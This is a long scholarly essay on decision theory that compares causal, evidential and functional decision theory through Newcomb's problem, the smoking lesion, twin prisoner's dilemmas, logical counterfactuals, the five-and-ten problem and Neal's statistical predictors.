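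For a causal theory, picking an act and picking a rule seem to give different answers in the standard Newcomb problem, even when the agent conditions on her observations. MacDermott and colleagues remark that reasonable problems of this kind are hard to construct. In the standard problem, the agent sees a closed box and $1,000. Neither is evidence about the forecast, so conditioning on them makes no difference. CDT and its updateless version still give different answers, which can only be because CDT sets the act and the updateless version sets the rule. A causal theorist who wants to defend two-boxing must therefore explain why an agent should set her act rather than her rule.

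### Is choosing an intervention?

One answer is that choosing is intervening. Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the quarrel between causal and evidential theorists is misplaced, because both sides could use EDT's formula and still disagree about whether to condition on the event that the agent takes one box or on an intervention that brings this event about. They locate the disagreement in "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making" (quoted in Stern, *Decision and Intervention*). The causal theorist thinks that a person who decides intervenes, and the evidential theorist denies this.

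The argument relies on the Causal Markov Condition. Stern explains in *The Chances of Choices* that this axiom implies two variables are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have conditioned on something they both cause. An intervention on the act is a cause of the act that has no causes in the graph. It therefore shares no cause with the forecast, so it is no evidence about the forecast. If the agent conditions on intervening, the opaque box is equally likely to be full whether the agent takes one box or two, and EDT's formula favours two-boxing by $1,000.

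In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) extended this proposal to cases with crystal balls and time travellers. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, his theory disagrees with orthodox CDT only when an agent has foreknowledge, meaning that a future event has caused the agent to know about it. The agent in Newcomb's problem has no foreknowledge, so Hitchcock's theory, like orthodox CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

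The proposal replaces a disagreement about principles with a question about how people's choices come about. But in Newcomb's problem, the evidence seems to favour the one-boxer. The agent can believe she is intervening only if she believes the predictor cannot foresee her choice. The predictor has foreseen nearly everyone else's choice, and Stern points out that she has no reason to think she is an exception.

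We can calculate how confident she would have to be. Let q be her probability that she is intervening, and assume that it stays the same whichever option she takes. If she isn't intervening, the predictor is 99% accurate and one-boxing is worth $979,000 more. If she is, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. By EDT's formula she should take both boxes only if

$1,000 × q > $979,000 × (1 − q),

which requires q to be above about 99.9%.

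Stern says the two-boxer can reply that only an intervention is a genuine choice, and that principles of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should choose as if she were intervening, even though she should be confident that she isn't. In effect, the two-boxer sets q to 1, whatever the evidence. This protects the recommendation to two-box, but makes it a recommendation for a situation the agent almost certainly isn't in.

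The reply also needs further assumptions, because the Causal Markov Condition applies to objective chances and an agent has to act on her own degrees of belief. Stern illustrates this with two weather forecasters. One gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai an 80% chance each, and the other gives them 40% each. You think each forecaster is equally likely to be right. If you then see rain in New Orleans, you should trust the first forecaster more, and your probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise from 60% to about 67%, even though neither event influences the other. In the same way, an agent who is unsure of the chances might treat her own intervention as evidence about something it doesn't affect.

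In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern considers two conditions on genuine choice that would close the gap. Chance transparency requires the agent to be certain how likely she is to choose each option. The stronger condition, chance indifference, requires the options to be equally likely. He needs the stronger condition for cases of foreknowledge, such as that of a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking would be good news for her because it would suggest that the low weight did not come from a dangerous genetic condition, but it would not remove the condition.

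Chance indifference supports two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it does so awkwardly, by ruling out a reliable predictor of genuine choices. If each option has a 50% chance just before the agent chooses, whatever happened earlier, the forecast can be right only half the time. EDT recommends one box only when accuracy is above 50.05%, so an evidential theorist would take both boxes too. Stern accepts that some readers will find such conditions too demanding, and suggests that their objection could become a new argument against CDT's recommendations.

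Schwarz raises a more basic difficulty in a blog post, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. Suppose the agent's disposition completely determines her choice, and the predictor errs only because it sees the disposition imperfectly. Nothing outside the disposition can then intervene on the act, yet she still has a decision to make. Or suppose random electrical fluctuations in her muscles occasionally move her hand. These would technically count as interventions, but they aren't things she does, and she would be foolish to choose by asking what to expect if one occurred.

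Schwarz at first thought that causal theorists could drop interventions and return to Lewis's method, using one causal model for a full box and another for an empty one. In *IDT again*, he concluded that the usual axioms for causal models make this hard. Because the agent should expect the predictor to have foreseen whatever she decides, Schwarz finds it difficult to derive two-boxing from causal models at all.

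### Two ways to justify a starting point

A two-boxer does better to treat do(D = d) as a supposition rather than as a belief about where her choice comes from. She then needs to defend the principle that only the effects of her act should count in choosing.

The two-boxer can't defend her way of supposing an act by pointing out that two-boxing dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, observe that every way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance, and hers already holds the forecast fixed.

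One-boxers must likewise justify treating the decision rule as what the agent sets. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) object to CDT's starting point, arguing that an accurate description of the world would not treat an action as a basic entity but would show it arising from neurons or transistors. But a decision rule arises from neurons or transistors too. In the discussion under *Decision theory*, one reply to a commenter was that an agent must regard whatever she sets as uncorrelated with everything except its effects. Someone who sets her rule therefore ignores how her upbringing shaped it, much as someone who sets her act ignores how her rule produced it. Both calculations leave out a real causal link, and we need some way to tell which links should be left out.

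### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is the standard test case. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance of the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion, and she values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000.

If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same values it gives to taking one box and taking two. The lesion corresponds to the agent's predisposition, the cancer to a forecast of two-boxing, and survival to a full box. CDT recommends smoking, which is better by $1,000 whether or not the agent has the lesion, and most people agree. Gibbard and Harper argued from these parallels that a consistent agent must either smoke and take two boxes or refrain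 and take one.

An agent who sets her rule can smoke and take one box. Suppose that the lesion works by giving people a rule that favours smoking:

```
lesion → decision rule → act → pleasure
lesion → cancer
```

In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who sets her rule cuts the arrow from the lesion to the rule. Her chance of cancer stays the same, and a rule to smoke gains her $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is downstream of the rule, so setting the rule changes the forecast. Sjölander draws the same contrast, with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the forecast but none to cancer. The lesion and the forecast both come before the act, so timing can't explain why setting the rule changes only the forecast.

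| Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | One box | Refrain |
| Intervene on the act | Two boxes | Smoke |
| Condition on the rule | One box | Refrain |
| Intervene on the rule | One box | Smoke |

The third row shows that thinking about rules isn't enough. A rule of smoking is a symptom of the lesion, so an agent who merely conditions on having such a rule will refrain from smoking. MacDermott and colleagues note that updateless EDT seems to differ from FDT only in cases like this, which philosophers suspect are badly defined.

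If the lesion works by making people crave cigarettes, the agent can notice whether she has the craving. Once she knows, she learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette, so EDT permits smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. To block it, Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that she doesn't know her own preferences, and they concede that the case is so contrived that philosophers should abandon it. They add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation to worry about. The case is therefore weak evidence against EDT, but it is still a fair test of setting the rule, because an agent who sets the rule smokes whether or not she notices a craving.

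Yudkowsky and Soares compare two contracts. A causal decision theorist would sign one that binds her to take one box. She would refuse one that binds her to give up smoking, even if it took effect before the cancer spread, because it would not improve her chance of survival. They argue that the cases differ because the predictor models how she reasons and the lesion doesn't.

Neal still thinks two-boxing is right for the same reason smoking is. Nozick demands that anyone who draws such a parallel explain why one case is less clear, and Neal offers an explanation. With the lesion there are only two possibilities, and we can easily see that smoking is better in both. A realistic predictor might use any of an enormous number of connections between people's histories and their choices. Neal argues that taking both boxes is better whichever connection is at work, but that seeing this takes more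 imagination. His explanation is plausible for predictors that rely on people's backgrounds, since their forecasts may not depend on the agent's rule. It is a weaker answer to someone who believes the predictor has read the rule itself.

### Last week's rule and today's

The lesion case also shows the danger of starting the calculation too early in the causal chain. Suppose the agent reasons as if she could choose whether to have the lesion, instead of choosing her rule. Without the lesion she refrains and probably lives, and with it she smokes and probably dies, so she concludes that it is better to be the kind of person who refrains. This calculation runs forward from real causes to their effects, just as Koppel's does, but it gives her no reason to refrain, because nothing she thinks about smoking will change whether she has the lesion.

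A natural principle is that an agent may set only what her deliberation can settle. This rules out the lesion. It clearly allows the act. Whether it allows the rule depends on when she has the rule, which the graph leaves out. For the woman who hears about the boxes this morning, we can draw two rules:

```
rule last week → forecast → payoff
rule last week → rule today → act → payoff
```

The predictor examined the rule the agent had last week. Her thinking this morning can affect only the rule she has today. Setting today's rule doesn't change the forecast, so two-boxing is better by $1,000, exactly as when she sets her act.

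The randomised trial of rules has the same limitation. The investigator trained people before the predictor examined them, so her results would help a teacher who wants pupils to do well. If she retrained people after the predictor had filled the boxes, training them to take both would earn them $1,000 more than training them to take one. A causal theorist can therefore accept everything MacDermott and colleagues prove about setting the rule in a physical model and still say that an agent at the boxes controls only her act.

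A one-boxer may reply that if the predictor is reliable, last week's rule and today's are unlikely to differ. If the woman settles on one box this morning, her rule last week was very probably to take one box. Causal theorists accept that today's rule is good evidence about last week's, but it doesn't influence last week's rule. The smoker's rule is also good evidence about the lesion, and it doesn't influence the lesion either.

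Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by holding that the agent settles what her decision function outputs, rather than setting a rule she has at a particular time. A function can't give one output last week and another today for the same input. They argue that an agent who has concluded that she should take one box, and is now 99% sure that it is full, still shouldn't take the other box as well. To imagine taking both, she has to imagine her decision function giving a different answer. The predictor would have worked out that same answer last week, so it would probably have left the box empty.

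This gives the woman at the boxes something to set other than her act or last week's state of her brain, but the physical model does not include it. An investigator can train people to follow a different rule, but MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to test what would follow if the same computation had a different result.

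## When does choosing a procedure require supposing something logically impossible?

It may not make sense to ask what would follow if a computation had a different result. In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor, a researcher on the theory of decision-making agents, illustrates the difficulty with a robot that discovers its behaviour comes from a program, A. The robot then chooses X over Y. Later it runs a copy of A on everything it had observed up to that choice, and the copy also outputs X. Yet when it was choosing, the robot believed it could have chosen Y. In a world where it did, A would output Y for those same inputs. But A's output for given inputs is as fixed as the answer to a sum, so the imagined world contains a contradiction.

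A supposition of this kind is a logical counterfactual. It is stranger than one of Lewis's small miracles, which break only a law of nature and so can be described without contradiction. Any description of a world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 contradicts itself.

The contradiction arises only if the robot's output changes while its program and inputs stay the same. Someone can imagine that a different upbringing had given her a different way of deciding without supposing anything impossible. She supposes something impossible only if she imagines that her actual way of deciding, given the same facts, had reached a different answer, which is what functional decision theory asks her to imagine.

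### What functional decision theory asks an agent to suppose

Yudkowsky and Soares build the theory on a relation they call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. In their example, two reliable calculators on different sides of the universe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if nothing in their histories connects them. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies a calculator's display, her note depends on the display because she would have written something else if it had shown something else. A coincidence does not count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

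FDT uses subjunctive dependence in the way that CDT uses causal dependence. An agent who follows FDT supposes that her decision function has a different output, changes whatever subjunctively depends on that output, and holds everything else fixed. She chooses the option a with the highest value of

E[U | do(F(x) = a)]

Here U is the payoff, F is the decision function she is running, x is what she has observed, and the variable F(x) in her model of the world stands for the function's output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of her that works like a second, slightly unreliable calculator. Setting F(x) to "one" makes her take only the opaque box and makes the predictor 99% likely to have filled it, so her expected payoff is $990,000. Setting it to "two" gives an expected payoff of $11,000.

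The formula looks like an ordinary intervention, but it depends on a graph that shows what changes along with F(x). Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer a general operation for working out what would follow if a given statement of logic or mathematics were true, but they do not know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has the graph. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for logical arrows. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they are unsure whether Pearl's kind of graph is suitable. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* also reports that no fully satisfactory formal account of logical counterfactuals exists.

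Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians are comfortable discussing what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may turn out to be impossible. This comparison fits an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do better than one who is almost certain that her function outputs "one" and must still imagine it outputting "two". The second agent is more like someone who has proved a theorem and then asks what the world would be like if it were false. She could derive any conclusion from that supposition and her proof, so she needs a rule about which inferences to leave out. A graph supplies one, because she only follows its arrows, but it does so by treating F(x) as a single variable and omitting the steps that lead from the program to its output.

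They also argue that two-boxers imagine something absurd, like a working calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. But this is easier to imagine than what FDT requires. A calculator can develop a fault, and an agent whose function outputs "one" could suffer a muscle spasm and grab both boxes. Either event would be unlikely but not contradictory, whereas it is contradictory to imagine that 3159 is the correct answer. Schwarz made a better objection to the two-boxer, that a malfunction is the wrong thing to think about when deciding what to do.

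An agent can avoid supposing something logically impossible by imagining that she had been running a different function all along. The predictor would then have studied that function, and she would not have to suppose anything about her actual function, d. Koppel's forward calculation avoids the impossibility this way, because it starts before the predictor studies her. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which the agent goes through a list of other functions, asks how well she would do with each, and imitates the best. They object that the predictor studied d, so to keep the forecast in line with her choice, she must suppose that the predictor treated d as if it behaved like the function on her list, which again means supposing something false about d. This objection works if she imagines switching functions after the predictor has finished, but not if she imagines having run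 the other function from the start.

### Two agents with the same code

Starting earlier is harder to defend when nobody has examined the agent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her twin, who reasons exactly as she does, sit in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent receives the following amounts.

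| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with cooperation in place of one-boxing and a cooperative twin in place of a full box. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A causal decision theorist defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each.

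MacDermott and colleagues give the two agents identical source code and show that "setting my rule" can then mean two different things. In a physical model, each machine translates the source code into a rule and stores its own copy:

```
source code → my rule → my act → payoff
source code → twin's rule → twin's act → payoff
```

Setting my rule changes what my machine has stored but doesn't affect the twin's machine. If the twin cooperates with probability p, a rule to cooperate is worth p × $1,000,000, and a rule to defect is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. I should therefore defect, just as I should if I could set only my act. So an agent who sets her rule in a physical model takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against her twin.

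In what MacDermott and colleagues call a logical-causal model, to set my rule is to change what this source code turns into wherever anyone runs it:

```
my rule → my act → payoff
my rule → twin's rule → twin's act → payoff
```

If the rule is to cooperate, we both cooperate and I get $1,000,000. If the rule is to defect, we both defect and I get $1,000, so cooperating is better by $999,000. But the source code produces only one of these rules, so one of my two calculations supposes something logically impossible.

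A programmer who is still writing the code has an easier time, because she can write either a program that cooperates or one that defects. The twin will receive a copy, so the cooperative program earns $1,000,000 and the other $1,000. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a case in which the timing matters. An agent can rewrite itself before somebody copies it, and both copies can rewrite themselves before they play. CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate at the first opportunity, because the copy will inherit the change. If the agent misses that chance, CDT recommends against making the same change later, because the other copy is by then a separate machine.

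| What the agent or programmer sets | Does the twin change too? | Better choice | Is a logical falsehood involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My act | No | Defect | No |
| The rule stored in my machine | No | Defect | No |
| The source code, before the copying | Yes | Cooperate | No |
| The output of the existing source code | Yes | Cooperate | Yes, for one of the options |

In the standard Newcomb problem, unlike in the twins' problem, the predictor has examined the agent, so her rule physically affects the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues observe that the physical and logical-causal models are then the same, and setting the rule favours one-boxing in both. One-boxing therefore doesn't require a logical counterfactual if the agent may set the rule that the predictor examined.

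The woman who first hears about the boxes this morning may not have that option. If she can set only the rule she has today, the rule she had last week is in effect her twin. She can then reach one-boxing by setting something only if she goes back to a time before the predictor examined her, as Koppel proposes, or sets the output of a computation she carried out on both days, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. A causal decision theorist thinks she may do neither.

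In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong adds a reason to doubt that the link between twins is simply a fact about the world. He imagines two people who can each choose A or B. A predictor knows that either of them will choose A if told that the other will choose A, and also if told that the other will make the same choice. It tells the first person that the other will choose A, and tells the second that the other will make the same choice as her. The first person treats the other's choice as fixed, while the second treats it as varying with her own. Both statements are true of the same pair. Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals are more about what an agent knows than about the world.

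### The five-and-ten problem

Perhaps an agent could avoid supposing impossible things by using the "if" of formal logic instead of "would". In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. An agent that knows its own program could search for proofs of statements such as "if I take this option, I get at least $10", and choose the option with the highest guaranteed payoff. Taylor notes that decision theorists have developed theories of this sort. The five-and-ten problem shows how they can go wrong.

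An agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and it gets whichever one it takes. Let C be the statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing". Suppose the agent is programmed to search for a proof of C, take the five if it finds one, and take the ten otherwise. This rule is meant to stop the agent from taking the ten if doing so would leave it with nothing. But the agent can reason as follows.

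1. Suppose that there is a proof of C. The agent will find it and take the five.
2. If the agent takes the five, it doesn't take the ten. The "if" part of C is then false, so C is true.
3. Therefore, if there is a proof of C, C is true. The agent can prove this much just by examining its own program.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, concerns formal systems that can describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C is true", it can also prove C.
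5. So the agent proves C and takes the five.

This reasoning is valid, and C is true because the agent doesn't take the ten. For the same reason, the statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" is also true. The mistake is to use such a statement to judge what the agent would get by taking the ten. Philosophers call the conclusion a spurious counterfactual.

Someone who uses an intervention avoids the trap. She replaces the line that fixes her choice with "ten", runs the model forward, and finds that she gets $10. Leong therefore attributes the problem to systems that use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, and he expects almost any other approach to avoid it. The example challenges the idea that a deterministic agent could choose well without supposing anything about the options it will reject.

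EDT has a similar weakness. If an agent is certain that she will take the five, then taking the ten has probability zero, and the expected payoff given that she takes it is undefined. Making her slightly less certain does not always solve the problem, as a case described by Yudkowsky and Soares shows. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, and she expects to lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief about herself.

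One repair for agents that reason by proof is the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will take some option, it immediately takes another. As long as its reasoning is consistent, it can then never prove in advance what it will do, so the argument about the $5 note fails. But this repair fails in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of a fault in its reasoning, and the troll counts using the chicken rule as a fault. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only because of a fault, so if it crossed, the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem again, the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never crosses, even though the bridge would have been safe.

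### Different code instead of impossible code

Taylor thinks no account of logical counterfactuals can succeed, because reasoning about a contradictory world must eventually run into the contradiction. She offers two ways to do without them.

Under what Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had chosen Y. While it is deciding, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so both options are possible from its point of view and it can ask what follows from each. Once it has run its own program, all the statements about Y become true in the empty way that C was. The drawback, in her view, is that two agents who know different amounts will disagree about which options another agent had, so it is hard for either to say whether the other chose well. An agent that relies on the "if" of logic can also run into the five-and-ten problem. Abram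 Demski, who commented on her essay, would use conditional probabilities instead, but treat them as basic rather than define them as ratios of other probabilities. An agent could then judge what follows from an option even if it gives that option probability zero, and Demski believes this can avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

Taylor has come to prefer her other proposal, which she calls policy-dependent source code. No program can follow two different policies, so if the robot had chosen Y after seeing what it saw, its program would have been a different one, B, instead of A. The robot would then have read B when it looked at its own code, and it would not have been in the situation it was trying to imagine. No contradiction arises, but what an agent sees depends on what it would do later. Taylor accepts that such a supposition has implications backward in time, for example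 that the robot's programmers wrote B. This resembles Leong's view that a different choice requires a different past, except that the difference begins in the code.

Demski worries about how different that past might have to be. Suppose an agent has repeatedly chosen between left, which pays $10, and right, which pays $5, and has learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a world where its programming would send it right despite what it has learned. That world may be very unlike ours. The agent might conclude that right usually pays $100 there, and so go right and receive only $5. Taylor answers that a logical counterfactual is worse, since it asks the agent to imagine that right is the best choice for a perfect maximiser of its actual goals. It is easier to imagine that the agent has other goals or doesn't maximise anything. Demski found this more plausible than he had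 at first but still expected the problem to remain. Taylor compares the case to the smoking lesion and expects her approach to have a lot in common with EDT. Her proposal is consistent, but an agent that uses it could still mistake an action that only indicates a good outcome for one that brings it about.

In the same discussion, Koppel suggested a smaller change. In the imagined world, the robot runs A′, which is exactly like A except that it outputs Y in this one situation. He handles counterfactuals in general this way, by copying a program and replacing a single line. Taylor agreed that this was a version of her proposal that changes the code as little as possible. It also addresses Demski's worry, since a world with A′ need not be strange in any other way. But we still have to decide which copies of A to replace. If I replace only the copy in my machine, my twin still runs A, and I should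 defect. If I replace the original before anyone copies it, we both run A′, and I should cooperate.

Leong's method in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* leaves a similar decision open. He objects that FDT still supposes that a function outputs b when it really outputs a. He would look instead for a similar function that does output b and substitute it wherever the original appears. To find the alternatives, the agent deliberately forgets some of what it knows about itself until more than one choice is consistent with the rest. In the five-and-ten problem, it forgets that it is trying to get as much money as possible, and remembers only that it takes the five with some probability p. Its expected payoff is

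5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest when p is zero, so it should take the ten. This is much simpler than the chicken rule. With the twins, however, the result depends on what I forget. If I forget what both of us will do but remember that we will do the same, I should cooperate. If I keep an estimate of what my twin will do and forget that our choices match, I should defect. Leong has no general rule about what to erase, and he describes his scheme as informal.

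### Can anyone explain counterfactuals without using them?

These proposals differ on what should change when an agent imagines making another choice, and Leong came to doubt that anything more basic than counterfactuals could settle the question. He argued that counterfactuals can be understood only from within what he calls the counterfactual perspective, and offered the $1,000 prize for work on this idea.

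The circle appears when we try to justify one way of imagining alternatives over another. A natural justification is that agents who use it do better. But this compares what happens to them with what would have happened if they had used a different way, and that comparison already requires some way of imagining alternatives. Leong doesn't conclude that we should stop using counterfactuals. He thinks a circular justification may be acceptable if the only other choice is to have none, and he regards our use of counterfactuals as a habit evolution gave us.

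Koppel replied with his dice game explanation. Someone who knows the rules of the game and the odds of the die can work out in three steps whether Mary would have won with a 4. None of the steps requires already understanding counterfactuals, so the calculation isn't circular. But this does not answer Leong's question about justification, because the method takes the program as given. We could tell the two dealers apart only because somebody had told us whether the roll would have been the same, and Leong can ask what that "would" means.

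Steven Byrnes, who also took part in the discussion, doubted that there is any deeper notion of a counterfactual to find. He thinks brains build models of the world, and that counterfactual reasoning is a family of operations on those models, which tells us about reality only as far as the models do. He would explain a bad choice in Newcomb's problem by the person's history and how she understood the question. He compares her to an image classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat, an error that reveals no deep truth about classification. This is a sensible account of how people reason, but Leong wanted to know how they should reason. Byrnes allowed that some people's habits of reasoning serve their goals better than others', and Leong replied that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to talk about what works well without counterfactuals.

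The winner of the prize, who writes as tailcalled (2022), argues in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* that causation is real and counterfactuals are made up. The universe seems to have begun in a very orderly state and grown less orderly since. We should expect this if earlier states produce later ones, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence otherwise. Counterfactuals are altered versions of this causal process, which we invent as a convenient way to ask questions about it.

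tailcalled then tries to justify causal reasoning with less circularity. Suppose we must choose between two programs that behave identically, except that one follows CDT in more of its decisions. If a program affects the world only through its outputs, the one that follows CDT more often can be expected to do better. The argument also assumes unlimited computing power and a designer who cares only about consequences. As tailcalled points out, it fails if the code can affect the world in other ways, for example because it is in a public repository where others can read it and predict what the program will do. The argument therefore excludes Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor reads the agent. Martín Soto objected that it is also circular, because we already need a decision theory to judge that one program does better than another.

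An appeal to evolution partly answers Soto. Evolution produces many slightly different organisms, and some leave more descendants, so nobody has to imagine what other organisms would have done. We can then observe that agents who reason causally have become common, instead of claiming that agents would do better with causal reasoning. But tailcalled finds it more illuminating to say that they became common because of how they reason, and admits that this "because" may bring back some of the circularity. The evolutionary account may explain why we have counterfactuals, but it gives little guidance on whether someone facing a predictor should set her act or her rule.

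If Leong's argument is sound, it applies to forward reasoning too. Koppel's agent has to suppose a rule that she may not have, and to explain why this should guide her choice, we would have to say something about how she would fare if she chose differently. But the two-boxer's comparison of acts needs the same kind of explanation, so the argument favors neither. It also does not make Koppel's calculation a counterfactual in the narrow sense. The agent can calculate forward from each rule without reasoning back from an outcome, even if our reasons for trusting the calculation are circular, just as an ordinary proof does not assume its own conclusion even though we cannot justify logic without using logic.

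The circle also matters less when we can observe the situations being compared. In the randomised trial of decision rules, both of the situations that Koppel's agent compares really occur, though to different people, and we only have to assume that the groups are otherwise alike. The twin who sets the output of the shared source code has no such evidence, because no person or machine could run that code on the same inputs and get the other result.

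## Does it matter how the predictor makes its prediction?

The randomised trial of decision rules favours one-boxing only if the predictor looks at something that the training changed. Most writers don't say what the predictor looks at. Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people have not pictured the problem concretely. He describes two methods of prediction in enough detail to work out the right response to each. One predictor uses statistics about people who resemble the participant, and the other simulates her thoughts. He concludes that CDT correctly recommends taking two boxes against the first and one box against the second.

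### Predicting from statistics

In Neal's realistic scenario, the predictor measures and questions participants in an examination room, then fills the boxes before they enter a second room to think. The predictor sorts people into categories, perhaps sixteen of them based on four facts: whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Height probably has little effect on how anyone reasons about boxes, but it correlates with sex, which might correlate with the choice. The method only requires some groups to take one box more often than others, which is plausible because groups of people differ in almost everything else.

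Suppose 80% of people are in a group where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a group where 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in each group, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants the same accuracy for both, so he lets the predictor randomise. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. One-boxers make up 4% + 11% = 15% of the population, and those correctly predicted make up 0.139 × 4% + 11% = 11.6%, which is 77% of all one-boxers. The predictor is also correct for 77% of two-boxers. At that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking two.

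The predictor can't get these statistics by asking people what they would do, because they may act differently when the money is real. Neal imagines a rich and unscrupulous predictor who puts a sample of people through what they believe is the real game, with bribed witnesses to vouch for the predictor's accuracy. People's choices may depend on the accuracy they have heard about, so the predictor tries new samples until the accuracy it can achieve matches the accuracy it claims, which makes the claim true from then on.

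The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did something similar on a small scale in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, though no such program existed, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted about 70% of the choices. Neal notes that this figure is probably too high because they picked the rule using the same 40 people.

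It is harder to ensure that the accuracy figure applies to a particular participant, given everything she knows about herself. In a story by Viger and colleagues, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she knows that nearly all her classmates take two boxes, she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides, and EDT then also recommends taking both. Neal's remedy is to keep participants ignorant of their category. A participant who doesn't know hers should expect the predictor to be right about her at the advertised rate, whichever option she takes.

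Even if a participant knows which category she is in, her estimate of the predictor's accuracy may not change much. Neal works out a case with two groups, containing 80% and 20% of the population, and an overall accuracy of 70%. A participant with no idea how either group tends to choose should put the accuracy in her own case at about 72% if she is in the larger group and 63% if she is in the smaller. Both are well above the 50.05% above which EDT and CDT recommend different choices. Private knowledge could still undermine the set-up, for instance if she thinks of an unusual argument and doubts that the statistics apply to people like her. Neal needs only a version of the game that we can imagine without magic, so he doesn't insist that anyone could run it perfectly.

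### One prediction for everybody

Neal introduces the impersonal Newcomb problem to show why taking two boxes is the right choice here. In this version, the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. The predictor has found out what share of them would take one box. If that share is more than half, every participant's opaque box contains the million. Otherwise, every opaque box is empty. Participants know that the share is either 80% or 20%, but not which.

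A participant who thinks the two figures equally likely, and considers herself typical, can treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, the probability that the share is 80% becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If she takes both, the probability that it is 20% becomes 0.8. She is therefore in the same position as someone facing an ordinary predictor with 80% accuracy, and under EDT the expected value is $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for two.

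But every participant in Toronto finds the same thing in the opaque box. If it is full, one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. If it is empty, one-boxers leave with nothing and two-boxers with $1,000. Two-boxers are richer either way, so one-boxers can't use their usual objection that two-boxers would be rich if they were so clever. A one-boxer expects to do better only because she takes her own choice as evidence of what most people do.

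A vote can have the same structure. In one example, a referendum passes if more than half of those eligible vote yes, and one supporter cares only about her own benefit. EDT may recommend that she vote, because her voting would be evidence that people like her are voting too. Neal changes the example so that the voter is tolerant, which has made her a liberal, and also conscientious, which makes most people conservative. She believes that conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way as one another. Her voting would be evidence of a high conservative turnout, so EDT recommends that she stay at home. Even people who like the evidential argument for voting may find this hard to accept.

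In the standard problem, unlike the impersonal one, the predictor's forecasts vary from person to person, and one-boxers leave richer on average. Neal argues that this difference doesn't matter if the forecasts come from statistics. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose descendants differ in religion, diet and reading. A predictor there is 80% accurate, perhaps by using church membership lists or bowling scores. He argues that taking both boxes is better whatever connects the forecasts to the choices, so a participant who doesn't know the connection should also take both.

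Evidential theorists reject that last step. The philosopher John Pollock imagined that the predictor relies on a gene, and that the participant can pay $500 for a test that shows which variant she has, and so what is in the box. She would then take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock and Neal say she should keep the $500 and take both now. Arif Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because once she knows the result, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents.

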